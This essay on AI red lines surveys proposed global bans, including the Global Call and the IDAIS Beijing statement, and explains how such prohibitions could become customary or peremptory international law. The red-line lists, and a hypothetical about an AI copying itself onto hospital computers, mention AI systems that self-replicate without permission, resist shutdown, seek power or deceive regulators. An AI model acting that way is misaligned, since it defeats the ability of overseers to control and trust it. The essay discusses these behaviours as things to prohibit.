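# How AI red lines could become binding on all states without agreement on values

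## What AI red lines are and what could make them binding

An AI red line is a proposed worldwide prohibition on a use, behaviour or capability of artificial intelligence, one that would hold whatever the benefits of crossing it. Well-known examples are bans on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without human permission. Scientists, former heads of state and campaigners have circulated lists of such prohibitions since 2024, but none has yet become law for every state. Whether any could become binding depends partly on the technology and partly on the much older problem of how a prohibition comes to bind governments that disagree about religion, politics and morals.

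### Red lines, thresholds, policies and regulations

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, defines red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Being unconditional distinguishes these prohibitions from several other kinds of limit on AI that are also called red lines.

A risk threshold is a level of danger or capability at which somebody has to act. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would count as intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A developer that adds enough safeguards may therefore carry on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines as resting instead on "prohibition rather than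 managed mitigation". The paper also counts some threshold laws as steps towards red lines, citing California's Senate Bill 53, which concerns risks of events causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But the duties it describes under that law work like a threshold, because they require developers to assess such risks and publish plans for mitigating them.

A company's policy binds only that company, and only for as long as the company keeps it. OpenAI, for example, has committed to halting development of models above a critical level of cyberattack capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Companies can also make such promises together. The accord reported in Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) was described as "morally binding", but it put no legal duty on any state.

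Ordinary regulation usually sets conditions on an activity that lawmakers want to continue, and it applies within one jurisdiction. The European Union's AI Act consists largely of such conditions, though it also bans outright some practices that pose an "unacceptable risk". Those bans resemble red lines in form, but they are the law of one bloc. Elsewhere the rules are often not legally binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. It found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law.

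### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

AI red lines can restrict how people use a system or how the system itself behaves. The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, on the OECD's AI policy site, gives an example of each. A ban on AI for mass surveillance in public spaces restricts use, because nobody may deploy a system for that purpose even if it is technically capable of it. A red line on behaviour applies whatever the user wants, so an AI agent must never track the neighbours' movements, even when its user asks it to do so for security.

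A red line on a capability applies whether or not the system ever uses it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, where participants discussed a rule that publicly deployed advanced systems must not be able to generate child sexual abuse material. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), contains a much broader red line. Its first article would bar states from developing or deploying superintelligence (AI far more capable than the most capable humans in most or all domains) by any means.

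The type of ban determines when anyone can enforce it. A ban on a use works like most criminal law, with penalties after the fact. A ban on a capability requires somebody to test the system before release. Schwab and colleagues add a third category, bans on outcomes, which target a harmful result regardless of design or intent and depend on incident reporting and liability. In their sample, bans on uses outnumber bans on capabilities by nearly four to one, "so enforcement waits on harm", which is tolerable for fraud but much less so for irreversible harm.

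Campaigners do not keep the categories strictly apart. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which defines capabilities instead. The difference matters because a system that could copy itself but reliably refuses would comply with a rule against copying itself. The same system would be shown to violate a rule against being *able* to copy itself as soon as one tester, by whatever trick, got it to do so.

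### The Global Call and the Beijing statement

Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call on 22 September 2025 at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting. Its signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" and to have those lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", both by the end of 2026. Three non-profit and university groups organised the call: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

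The campaign's launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 individuals and 70 organizations as signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. Among them were Mary Robinson, Juan Manuel Santos, Joseph Stiglitz and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but their chief executives did not, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. The campaign has since passed 300 individuals and 90 organizations. It invited people and organizations to sign, not states, so the signatures do not bind any government.

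The organisers' timetable was more modest than their headline demand. They hoped that by the end of 2026 there would be either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them. Either would have left the operational rules and enforcement for later. Five weeks before the end of 2026, the head of the UN was still asking for safeguards within another year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

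The campaign published examples of red lines but did not endorse any particular one, and it left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This made the text easier to sign, since people who disagree about banning autonomous weapons can still agree that some lines should exist. The signatures are therefore evidence of support for having red lines, but rather weak evidence of support for any particular one.

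The Beijing statement of March 2024 was more definite. It came out of the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), one of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the 24 experts who signed it included Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, reports that the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials at a private meeting the next day and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", which falls short of a commitment.

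IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names five red lines and sketches how to enforce them. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines.

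| Subject | *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, examples | IDAIS, Beijing 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No handing of launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | None |
| Autonomous weapons | No killing without meaningful human control and clear accountability | None |
| Surveillance | No social scoring or mass surveillance | None |
| Impersonation | No deceiving users into thinking an AI is human | None |
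| Children | No child sexual abuse material; no hidden or manipulative contact with minors | None |
| Persuasion | No use of superhuman persuasion to manipulate large populations | None |
| Cyberattacks | No uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | No system able to carry out seriously damaging attacks autonomously |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No deployment of systems that facilitate their development | No substantial help in designing them |
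| Replication and improvement | No systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorization | No copying or self-improvement without human approval and assistance |
| Shutdown | No systems that humans cannot terminate at once after losing control | None |
| Power seeking | None | No actions that unduly increase a system's power and influence |
| Deception | None | No system able to mislead designers or regulators consistently about the other lines |

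The lists overlap on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and replication and self-improvement. Every line in the Beijing statement concerns AI systems themselves, and its signatories justified the whole list by the danger of catastrophe, citing the Cold War effort to avoid nuclear war as a precedent. They did not appeal to human rights or dignity. Most of the Global Call's examples concern how people and governments use AI, and some, especially surveillance, involve how a state may treat its own citizens. An argument from common danger does not obviously justify red lines of that kind.

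Later IDAIS meetings kept to the narrower scope. The most recent, in 2026, produced a declaration on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### What makes a line workable

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed both documents. In 2025 he and eight co-authors set out what a good red line would look like, in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. They named three desirable properties:

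- Clarity: the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- Obvious unacceptability: a violation is a severe harm and clearly offends against societal norms.
- Universality: the line applies consistently across contexts, places and times.

They also wanted compliance to be hard enough to force better engineering, well beyond a filter on a system's outputs.

Russell and his co-authors then listed nine candidate red lines and conceded that some do not meet their criteria. One of these is "No advising on weapons of mass destruction", which appears on practically every list of red lines but is difficult to define because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge. Defamation has grey areas, and its legal definition varies by country. Discrimination raises the same problem because the categories of people whom the law protects vary widely.

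These failures differ. The weapons line is unclear, which is a problem experts can work on. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes one method: set one boundary where the behaviour is definitely acceptable and another where it is definitely not, then use case studies to shrink the grey area between them. According to the essay, self-replication may be possible to define clearly because it involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is harder to define, since an assistant that looks for more computing power to finish a harmless task might already qualify, but the essay argues that a specific enough definition is possible and suggests one.

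A red line precise enough for a regulator to measure can still miss the danger it was meant to prevent, though. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said of red lines on automated AI research, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivated it.

Countries differ on defamation and discrimination because they disagree about what people owe one another, so better drafting will not fix those red lines as it can others. A sharper definition would only make the disagreement easier to see. Even the criterion of obvious unacceptability appeals to "societal norms" without specifying whose.

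### Four legal forms

A red line that meets all of Russell's criteria still needs a legal form to be binding. International law mainly binds states, so if a worldwide rule forbids a certain kind of AI system, each government has to turn the rule into domestic law and enforce it against the companies and people under its jurisdiction.

**Soft law** consists of declarations, recommendations and pledges that create expectations but no legal duty. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which calls for a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. A state that ignores the recommendation breaches no legal obligation by doing so, though it may be breaking other law. Soft law can still embarrass a government, give campaigners a text to quote and prepare the way for binding rules.

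**A treaty** is a written agreement between states. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which governs how treaties work, a treaty places no obligation on an outside state without that state's consent. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on the subject, but it does not bind countries that stay out. This is a weakness for a red line, because the government most tempted to cross it can decline to sign. To compensate, the superintelligence agreement mentioned above would deny non-members access to advanced AI chips and the means of making them. That would put pressure on outsiders, possibly a great deal of it, but would not create a legal duty.

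**Customary international law**, or custom, is unwritten. It arises when states generally act in a certain way and accept that the law requires them to. *Identification of customary international law* (2018) gives the test as a general practice "accepted as law"; it was produced by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for clarifying and developing international law. Custom applies even to states that never signed anything, so it is the first of these forms that can bind a government against its present wishes. The exception is a persistent objector, meaning a state that openly and steadily rejects a rule while the rule is forming.

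A **peremptory norm**, or *jus cogens*, is a rule that no state can escape by treaty or by objecting to it. A treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void, so an agreement between two governments to commit genocide would have no legal force. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) state that the persistent objector rule does not apply to these norms, so they bind every state. The Commission's non-exhaustive list of examples has eight entries, including the prohibitions of aggression, slavery and torture, but none is about a particular technology.

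### Binding states that disagree

Only custom and peremptory norms can bind a state that has not agreed in writing, and only peremptory norms bind a state that persistently objects. The International Law Commission writes that peremptory norms "reflect and protect fundamental values of the international community". If this were a requirement, it would be discouraging for AI red lines, because there is lasting disagreement among peoples and governments about what is good, right or sacred. This value pluralism is clear in their views on privacy, free expression and the authority of the state.

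But the Commission's criteria for identifying a peremptory norm concern whether states accept and recognize the rule as one that allows no exceptions, not their reasons for doing so. A government need not give its reasons for joining a treaty either, and custom requires acceptance as law, which differs from moral approval. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* rely on a similar idea when they call red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree, since all of them would suffer in a disaster that crosses borders.

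This may not be enough. Governments that accept a rule only because it suits them may drop it when it no longer does. Rules that are now peremptory, such as those against slavery and torture, may have gained that status because people came to find these practices abhorrent, and legal acceptance followed. If so, the rules owe their status to shared values, and meeting the formal test only confirmed it. This leaves open whether a rule can bind everyone when the parties do not share the values usually used to justify it.

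## How a prohibition becomes customary or peremptory law

Customary international law can bind a state that has signed no treaty. The standard guide to identifying customary rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), which is not binding but reflects the method that states and international courts already use. A judge or government lawyer who follows it asks whether states generally behave in a certain way and, separately, whether they do so because they think the law requires it or gives them a right to. A customary rule needs both, because behaviour alone is only a habit and a belief that something is the law, without matching behaviour, is "mere aspiration".

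### What counts as practice

State practice includes what states say as well as what they do. Deploying a weapon, passing a law, voting on a UN resolution and sending a diplomatic protest all count. The practice can come from any branch of government. It can also include how a state treats its own nationals, which matters for red lines on domestic surveillance.

When branches of a state's government disagree, the investigator has to consider the state's practice as a whole. Greece's Supreme Court once held that a foreign state's immunity from lawsuits did not cover what its armed forces did during a war. But the government refused to enforce the ruling, a special Greek court took the opposite view, and the Supreme Court later changed its position. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, concluded in 2012 that Greek practice as a whole contradicted the original ruling.

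Other states also have to know about the conduct. A government that secretly decided never to let AI launch its missiles would add nothing to a customary rule until others found out.

Conduct by companies, campaign groups, private individuals and armed groups does not create custom. International organisations can sometimes contribute, most clearly where member states have transferred powers to them, as they have to the European Union in some fields. The safety policies of AI developers and the signatures on the Global Call therefore do not count as practice, however many there are. They can still have an indirect effect, because if a government turns a company's promise into a legal duty, the government's act counts.

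Prohibitions raise a special difficulty because complying with one usually means doing nothing. Inaction can count as practice only when it is deliberate, and the Commission warns against assuming that it is. If a state has never built a self-copying AI system because it does not know how, its inaction does not count.

The practice must also be general, which means widespread, representative and consistent, but no fixed number of states has to take part. A rule about diplomacy may need wide participation because nearly every state sends and receives diplomats. For a rule about something few states can do, the practice of those few may be enough, provided the other states accept it as lawful.

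Investigators have to pay particular attention to specially affected states, which are those most involved in an activity or most likely to be affected by a rule. For navigation these include coastal states and states that register ships, and for foreign investment they include countries that receive capital and those that export it. A state's relative power does not make it specially affected. The United States and China would count as specially affected by a rule on training the most advanced AI because companies there do most of that training, and countries exposed to the resulting harm might also have a claim. It would be very hard to show that such a rule existed if either the United States or China openly acted against it.

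State practice need not be perfectly consistent, but it has to show a pattern. In 1951 the International Court of Justice refused to recognize a ten-mile limit on the lines that states draw across the mouths of bays, because some states used that limit and others used different ones. A pattern takes some time to appear, but there is no minimum period.

### How states show that they accept a rule as law

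*Opinio juris*, the acceptance of a practice as law, distinguishes legal duties from courtesy and prudence. For example, states regularly roll out red carpets for visiting leaders without believing that the law requires it.

The same distinction mattered in the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which France argued that Turkey had no right to prosecute a French officer after a collision on the high seas, partly because such prosecutions were rare. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, replied that rarity would show only that states had often chosen not to prosecute. A custom would exist only if they had abstained because they felt a duty to do so. An AI ban could fail to become customary law for the same reason. If every nuclear power keeps AI away from launch decisions because its generals do not trust the software, that practice does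 not show that these states feel legally bound.

The clearest evidence that a state accepts a rule as law is a public statement that the law permits, requires or forbids something. Governments make such statements in UN debates, court pleadings and military manuals, and in protests that call another state's conduct unlawful. The International Law Commission also considers a state more likely to be following what it believes is the law when it acts against its own clear interests. But conduct doesn't show acceptance if the state denies that the law requires it. For example, a state that pays for damage to a foreign embassy while insisting that it owes nothing has not accepted a duty to pay.

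A prohibition can become customary law without every state's agreement if acceptance is broad and representative and there is little or no objection. Deep division among states prevents this, as it did when the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in 1996.

Most governments don't comment on most of what other governments do. Their silence can count as acceptance if the conduct called for a reaction, usually because it harmed their interests or rights, and if they knew about it and had the time and ability to respond. Much AI development happens inside companies and ministries, out of other governments' sight, so their silence about it often won't count as acceptance.

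### Persistent objectors

A state that rejects a rule while it is forming can stay outside it, but the Commission sets strict conditions. The state must object clearly, and in a way that other states hear about, before the practice becomes law. If it first objects after that, the rule binds it and non-compliance is a breach. It must also repeat its objection whenever silence would suggest that it had given up. A spoken or written objection is enough, and the state does not have to protest on every occasion.

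The law of the sea shows how hard it can be for a state to keep objecting to an emerging rule. When states were gaining the right to claim up to 12 miles of territorial sea, some governments preferred three, four or six miles and would not accept wider claims against them. They had the legal right to keep objecting, but they eventually dropped their objections to get other things they wanted in an overall package on the law of the sea.

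A government that didn't want to be bound by an AI red line would therefore have to object early and publicly, and keep objecting. Some governments might find that embarrassing, but a powerful one with a strong interest in the technology might well do it anyway. If a significant number of states objected, the rule would not form at all.

Custom can also form within a limited group of states, often neighbours but sometimes states that share only an activity or an interest. The leading AI powers could in principle develop a customary rule that bound only one another. The test is stricter than for general custom, because every state in the group has to accept the rule.

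### How a treaty rule can spread to outsiders

A treaty binds only its parties, but a rule in it may also be customary law, which can bind other states. The treaty may record a customary rule that already exists or settle one that is still emerging. It may also create a new rule that states outside the treaty later accept as law. If the most important governments declined to join an AI treaty, its rules would have to spread in this last way.

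In the *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), Denmark and the Netherlands argued before the International Court of Justice that a treaty rule had become customary law. They disagreed with West Germany about how to divide the seabed, and they relied on a 1958 convention to which West Germany was not a party. The convention provided for equidistance, meaning a boundary on which every point is equally far from both coasts. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that this rule had since become custom, partly through the convention's influence and partly through what states had done afterwards. The court rejected their case, by 11 votes to 6 according to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*.

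The judges agreed that a treaty rule can come to bind states outside the treaty, but said that courts should not lightly conclude that one has. The rule must be of a kind that could serve as general law. State practice, including that of specially affected states, must be "both extensive and virtually uniform", and it must show a general recognition that a legal duty exists. Several of the examples offered to the court were not evidence of a customary rule, because the states concerned might only have been applying the convention, and their conduct did not show what they would have done without it.

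The best evidence that a treaty rule has become custom is how non-parties behave and how parties treat them. As more states join the treaty, fewer non-parties remain to supply that evidence. The Commission acknowledges this difficulty, but it also regards near-universal membership as a sign that a rule may have become custom.

Treaty rules can become customary law. The 1907 Hague regulations on land warfare were meant to revise the existing law rather than record it, but international lawyers later came to regard them as custom.

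### Why breaches need not destroy a rule

A rule can be customary law even if states sometimes break it. The International Court of Justice explained why in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American use of force against Nicaragua and support for rebels there. In paragraph 186 of the judgment, which the Commission quotes, the court held that states' conduct need only be generally consistent with a rule. Contrary acts should normally be treated as breaches of the rule, not as signs of a new one. If a state breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception that the rule contains, its defence tends "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even if the defence is a bad one.

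How states respond to a violation matters as much as the violation itself. Suppose investigators caught a state using a forbidden AI system. If the state denied it and other governments protested, the rule would survive and might grow stronger. If the state announced that no such rule existed, and other states stayed silent or followed its example, the rule would be at serious risk of losing its force.

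A prohibition can become customary law despite some hypocrisy, but states still have to follow it most of the time. If many governments condemned the prohibited conduct in public but engaged in it anyway, the prohibition would not become customary law.

### Outer space and "instant" custom

Few rules have become general law as quickly as those on outer space. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. In 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles under which all states may explore and use space freely and none may claim any part of it as territory. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made these principles binding on its parties.

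In 1965, the international lawyer Bin Cheng used the General Assembly's resolutions on space to argue that custom could be "instant". In his view, custom binds states because they accept a rule as law, and practice matters only as evidence that they do. This evidence usually takes a long time to build up. But if states declare directly what they accept, for instance in a clearly worded resolution, the evidence exists at once and a rule can form without any period of practice. The argument suited space well because only two countries could launch satellites in 1963, so it made little sense to wait for the others to show what they accepted through their conduct in orbit.

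Critics of the idea object that a vote is a poor substitute for conduct. States often vote for political reasons, their lawyers usually look less closely at a resolution than at a treaty, and supporting a principle is easy until somebody wants to break it. The Commission firmly agrees, writing that states and courts have not adopted theories that drop one of the two elements, that a resolution cannot create custom by itself, and that "there is no such thing as 'instant custom'". A resolution can still provide evidence of what states accept as law, or encourage the practice from which a rule later develops. The strength of that evidence depends on the resolution's wording and on how many states voted against it or abstained.

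The ordinary test can explain most of what happened in space. Satellites passed over other countries from 1957 onwards, and the governments of those countries generally did not protest, although they knew about the flights and had an obvious interest in them. The flights were practice by the states most involved, and silence in those circumstances counts as evidence of acceptance. The declaration then added further evidence. On this account the law formed quickly but not instantly, which fits the Commission's remark that custom has sometimes developed rapidly in space law.

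This explanation works better for the freedom to use space than for the ban on claiming it. States exercised the freedom every time they put a satellite in orbit. But when the ban began, no state could land people on the Moon, so the fact that none had seized it is weak evidence of deliberate restraint. The case for the ban therefore has to rest mostly on the declaration and the treaty, which is why Cheng's argument is strongest here.

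Bans on AI capabilities that nobody has yet built would start from the same position. A General Assembly resolution could quickly show what states accept, and agreement might be easier before any of them had a system to give up. Under the Commission's test, though, a ban would not become customary law until state practice supported it, and the most convincing practice would come from states that could build the capability but chose not to.

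### What makes a norm peremptory

Peremptory status closes the two ways out of an ordinary customary rule, persistent objection and a treaty that sets the rule aside.

Article 53 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a peremptory norm as one that "the international community of States as a whole" accepts and recognizes as allowing no derogation. States cannot contract out of such a norm, and only a later norm of the same character can change it. The convention has 119 parties and gives the definition only for its own purposes, but states and courts now use it more widely, as the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) explains.

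States must accept a peremptory norm both as law and as a rule that permits no exceptions. They must accept it as law because it must already be general international law, which usually means custom. Evidence that every government regards a rule as binding does not show that they accept no exceptions to it, because governments make special arrangements around many binding rules. The Commission's 1966 draft described a peremptory norm simply as one that allows no derogation, and governments added the words about acceptance at the conference that produced the convention.

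The further acceptance must come from "a very large and representative majority" of states. Unanimity is unnecessary, but a simple majority is not enough, and support must also extend across regions, legal systems and cultures. An American appeals court applied the test in *Buell v. Mitchell* (2001) when it considered whether international law forbade the death penalty. Only 61 countries, about 32 percent, had abolished it completely. The court held that abolition was not even customary law and so could not be peremptory.

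Once a norm becomes peremptory, a state that had persistently objected to the underlying custom loses its exemption. The norm could therefore bind a lone AI power against its will, but a group of objectors, especially one drawn from several regions, could probably prevent the norm from becoming peremptory. According to the Commission, objections from several states may be too few to stop a customary rule from forming but enough to stop it from becoming peremptory, because they suggest that the community of states as a whole has not accepted it as a rule without exceptions.

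The legal effects of a peremptory norm are close to what supporters of red lines want. A state cannot excuse a breach by pleading necessity or any other usual justification, so the norm applies whatever the benefits of breaking it. Any state may hold the violator responsible. If the breach is gross or systematic, all states must cooperate by lawful means to end it and must not recognize the resulting situation as lawful.

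However, the International Court of Justice held in 2006 that it does not gain the power to hear a case merely because the case concerns a peremptory norm.

The Commission's list of eight norms is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Commission collected norms it had called peremptory in earlier work and states that it did not apply its own test to them. It also left out some norms it had mentioned before, such as the prohibition of piracy, so a norm missing from the list may still be peremptory. New ones can also emerge. The conclusions are the work of an expert body. When the General Assembly first considered them, it could not agree on what to do and deferred the matter to its next session.

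### Shared values or shared acceptance

The Commission's remark about fundamental values appears to mean that a peremptory norm requires shared values, which AI red lines may lack. Its commentary gives some support for this reading, describing fundamental values as shared by the international community as a whole and as part of the reason for a norm's special status. Several governments have also linked peremptory norms to shared values. Slovenia, for example, spoke of "common and overarching values", and the legal scholar Nicolas Gagnon-Bergeron has called fundamental values the "only determinative feature" of peremptory norms. If this reading is right, states that disagree about privacy or the authority of government could not create a peremptory norm on those subjects until their values moved closer together.

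The same commentary also supports a reading in which states need to share only acceptance, not values. The Commission writes that values are not a criterion for identifying a peremptory norm, that nobody has to prove states share them, and that such proof could not replace proof of acceptance. Values can at most help confirm a conclusion that rests on other evidence. The Commission also declines to specify which values it means, calling that unnecessary and impractical. Governments could therefore disagree about why a practice is intolerable and still meet the test, provided they agreed that nobody may engage in it.

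The second reading is clearly the better account of the legal test, because the Commission addresses the point directly. The first reading may better explain why states would ever make a norm peremptory. Doing so requires governments to give up the freedom to make exceptions, including ones that might suit them later, and they are unlikely to do that for a rule that is merely convenient.

The shared value can be a minimal one. The Commission notes that courts and scholars have used "interests" and "values" interchangeably when discussing peremptory norms, and that the values behind these norms are generally humanitarian but do not have to be. Italy once described the norms as prohibiting conduct that threatens "the survival of States and peoples" as well as basic human values. Governments can share an interest in survival even if they agree on little else. This supports red lines on catastrophic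 AI risks much more than a ban on social scoring, because social scoring does not threaten other states' survival.

There is little precedent for a peremptory norm that rests on common danger alone. In a 1976 draft, the International Law Commission treated massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas as a breach of such a norm, but pollution is not among the eight entries on its 2022 list of peremptory norms. The prohibition of aggression comes closer, since every government has an interest in not being invaded, whatever its morals. But most people also think aggression is wrong, so it is hard to tell whether that interest would have been enough without the moral judgement.

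## How people with different values can agree on a ban

A government doesn't have to explain why it accepts a rule as law, but its reasons affect how long it will keep the rule. Philosophers and lawyers have described several ways people can agree on a rule while disagreeing about what is good or right, and have tried to explain which of these agreements last.

### Overlapping consensus and modus vivendi

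The American philosopher John Rawls thought that people in a free society would always disagree about religion, morality and the purpose of life, because only an oppressive state could make them agree. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he argued that they could still support the same basic principles of justice, each for reasons taken from their own outlook. He called this an overlapping consensus.

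In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) imagined three groups that all support religious toleration and other basic liberties. A religious group supports them because its account of faith leads to toleration. Followers of Immanuel Kant or John Stuart Mill support them because of what they believe about human freedom. The third group has no wider theory and simply thinks that these liberties normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the real example of the Catholic Church's Second Vatican Council, which declared a right to religious freedom in 1965 because it held that both God's word and reason reveal the dignity of the human person. An atheist can support the same right without believing in God's word.

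Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power and interest favours it. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so any toleration between them was a truce that either side would have ended once it became dominant. Rawls's test is whether each group would go on supporting the rule if it gained power over the others. An overlapping consensus passes this test, so it survives shifts in power and breaks only if some of the groups change their beliefs.

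Most agreements between rival governments look more like a truce, or modus vivendi, than an overlapping consensus. Rawls's example of a typical modus vivendi was a treaty between two states with conflicting aims, which each state keeps because breaking it would be against its interests. He developed the idea of an overlapping consensus for a single democracy, whose citizens share political traditions despite their disagreements. The world as a whole has much less of that common background.

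In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) extended his theory to international law. But he wrote of "peoples" instead of states, because he thought states as usually understood care mainly about their own power and interests. He also counted on agreement only among liberal peoples and the non-liberal peoples he considered decent. Jenkins's *Being Liberal Abroad* reports that many critics felt he had given up some of his liberalism to include the non-liberal peoples. Any worldwide consensus faces a similar trade-off, since it can demand less as it includes more outlooks.

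A truce is a risky basis for an AI red line because relative power in AI can change quickly. Suppose two governments banned self-copying AI systems only because each feared the other's. If one later became confident that it could control such systems and that its rival could not build them, it would have little reason to keep the ban. Still, a truce can be a useful start. Rawls argued that people may first accept toleration as a truce and that later generations may come to support it on its merits, but AI negotiators may not have that much time.

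### Agreeing on the result

Judges often agree about who should win a case without agreeing on a theory of justice. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (1995) wrote that they settle on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it, and say no more about fundamental principles than the case requires. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein opened his lectures on the subject with Mill's remark that people with different ultimate standards often agree about "secondary ends".

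Officials negotiating an AI red line could do the same. They might disagree about whether the state exists to serve individuals, or whether a machine could ever have moral standing. They could still agree that no AI system should copy itself onto a hospital's computers without permission, because doctors have to be able to rely on those computers.

This kind of agreement lasts as long as nobody has to discuss the deeper reasons for the ban. It can break when a new case comes up that the narrow reason does not settle. If an AI system copied itself to keep a hospital running during a cyberattack, the officials who had agreed to the ban would have to say what they meant it to protect, and they might find that they disagreed.

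People can also agree on an abstract phrase and leave the particulars for later. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives "freedom of speech" as an example. He argues that such phrases are crucial to writing a constitution, but that life under one depends on agreement about particular practices. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* uses abstract phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "universally unacceptable risks", which an inspector could not apply without more detail.

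*Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends incompletely theorized agreements for AI policy when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. But the paper is mainly about cooperation among people who work on AI policy, who have less to lose than rival governments if an agreement fails.

### Shared norms without a shared philosophy

In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought that the whole world could reach an unforced overlapping consensus on human rights, but doubted that everyone would accept the language of rights. Every society regards some killing as wrong. Saying that a person has a *right* to life also treats protection from being killed as something like a possession, which its owner can in principle give up and helps to enforce. Taylor traced this way of thinking to European law and philosophy.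 Critics such as Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, considered the legal culture built on it dangerously individualistic.

Taylor separated norms of conduct from the legal forms that express them and the philosophy that justifies them. He hoped that people could adopt a norm without also adopting all the Western law and philosophy attached to it. They did not even need to agree on a name for the value behind it. One scholar had proposed "human dignity", and another had rejected that as too Western and suggested "spiritual as well as material well-being" instead. Taylor thought the second phrase might be too vague, but that this did not matter because people only had to agree on conduct.

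An unforced consensus holds because each tradition supports the norm for its own reasons. It is likely to break if the norm's wording or enforcement commits everyone to one tradition's philosophy. Drafters of an AI red line can reduce this risk by describing conduct. A government can accept "No AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon" without accepting a theory of human dignity.

In *Thick and Thin* (1994), the American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that shared norms come from what people recognize in one another's moralities. Every society has a thick morality, full of its own history and detail, and the part that people in other societies recognize is thin morality. Walzer recalled watching marchers in Prague in 1989 who carried signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". He understood them at once, although he might well have disagreed with them about how to run a country.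 He expected any standards for all societies to be mostly prohibitions, on such things as murder, torture and tyranny. Thin morality depends on this recognition across cultures, and it is not enough when people need details, because they have to take those from their thick moralities.

### The argument for AI red lines

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, used a similar idea when he announced the Global Call. If nations cannot yet agree on what they want to do with AI, he said, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do", as HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) reports. The full argument needs three premises:

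1. States need less common ground to agree on a prohibition than to agree on a goal.
2. Some outcomes are bad on every major moral and political outlook.
3. States that agree on a rule will comply with it, whatever their reasons for agreeing.

If all three are true, states could keep to a ban without ever settling what AI is for.

Governments generally need less common ground to agree on a ban than on a shared goal, because a ban removes one option and leaves each of them free to pursue its own aims with the rest. The philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that human rights law follows this pattern. Rights not to be harmed have wide support, much more than rights to goods and services, but their scope is limited and they give less guidance.

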